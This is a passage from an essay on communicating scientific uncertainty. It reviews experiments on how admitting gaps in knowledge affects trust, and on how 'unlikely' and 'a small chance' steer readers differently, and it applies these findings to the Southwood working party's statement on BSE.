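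In their summary, they say that numerical uncertainty never had a negative effect, but their list includes experiments from 1995 in which students who were given a chemical's risk as a range trusted the source more but thought it less expert. Those students also thought the risk was higher, so in that case stating the uncertainty did cause some alarm.

Most ways of correcting a "no evidence" statement involve admitting a gap in knowledge, and studies have found mixed effects from doing so. In five experiments with 5,633 people, expressing uncertainty in words slightly lowered trust, while expressing it in numbers did not. A study of 2,701 people found that admitting gaps in knowledge about a vaccine lowered trust and support. Other studies found the opposite, including one in which people trusted scientists more when an estimate of earthquake risk included an explanation of its limits. A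 speaker who can put a number on the uncertainty should probably do so.

Gustafson and Rice warn that many of the studies were small, and that journals may have been less likely to publish null results. More importantly here, the review counts any fall in belief as a negative effect, even though someone who trusts beef less after learning that nobody has surveyed the cattle has reasoned well. It also leaves out experiments on whether readers understood the message correctly, so it can't show whether fuller statements give people more accurate beliefs.

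### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"

Two descriptions of the same probability can draw listeners' attention to opposite outcomes. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight pre-registered experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, people took "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean about the same, between 15% and 19% on average. But when asked to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility".

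"Unlikely" also made people think fewer scientists would agree with a forecast. In another experiment, 802 people read a forecast that global warming might reach 3°C. When the forecast said this was "unlikely", they guessed on average that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree with it. When it said there was "a small probability", they guessed 59, and when it gave a range of 10–33%, 62.

The results on alarm conflict. In that experiment, the wording made no difference to how concerned people were. In the next one, with more than 870 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely", for both temperature and rainfall. Juanchich and colleagues also describe an earlier study with a computer game, in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". A little more concern may be desirable when a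 danger is serious and people can do something about it.

These experiments dealt with climate and weather, and participants didn't have to make decisions such as what to feed a child. They still suggest that Southwood's working party chose the wrong words when it said it was "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health. That phrase would probably have led readers to think of reasons why people couldn't catch it, such as the long history of scrapie. "A small chance that people can catch BSE" would have been just as accurate, and more likely to make an abattoir manager ask what would happen if they could.
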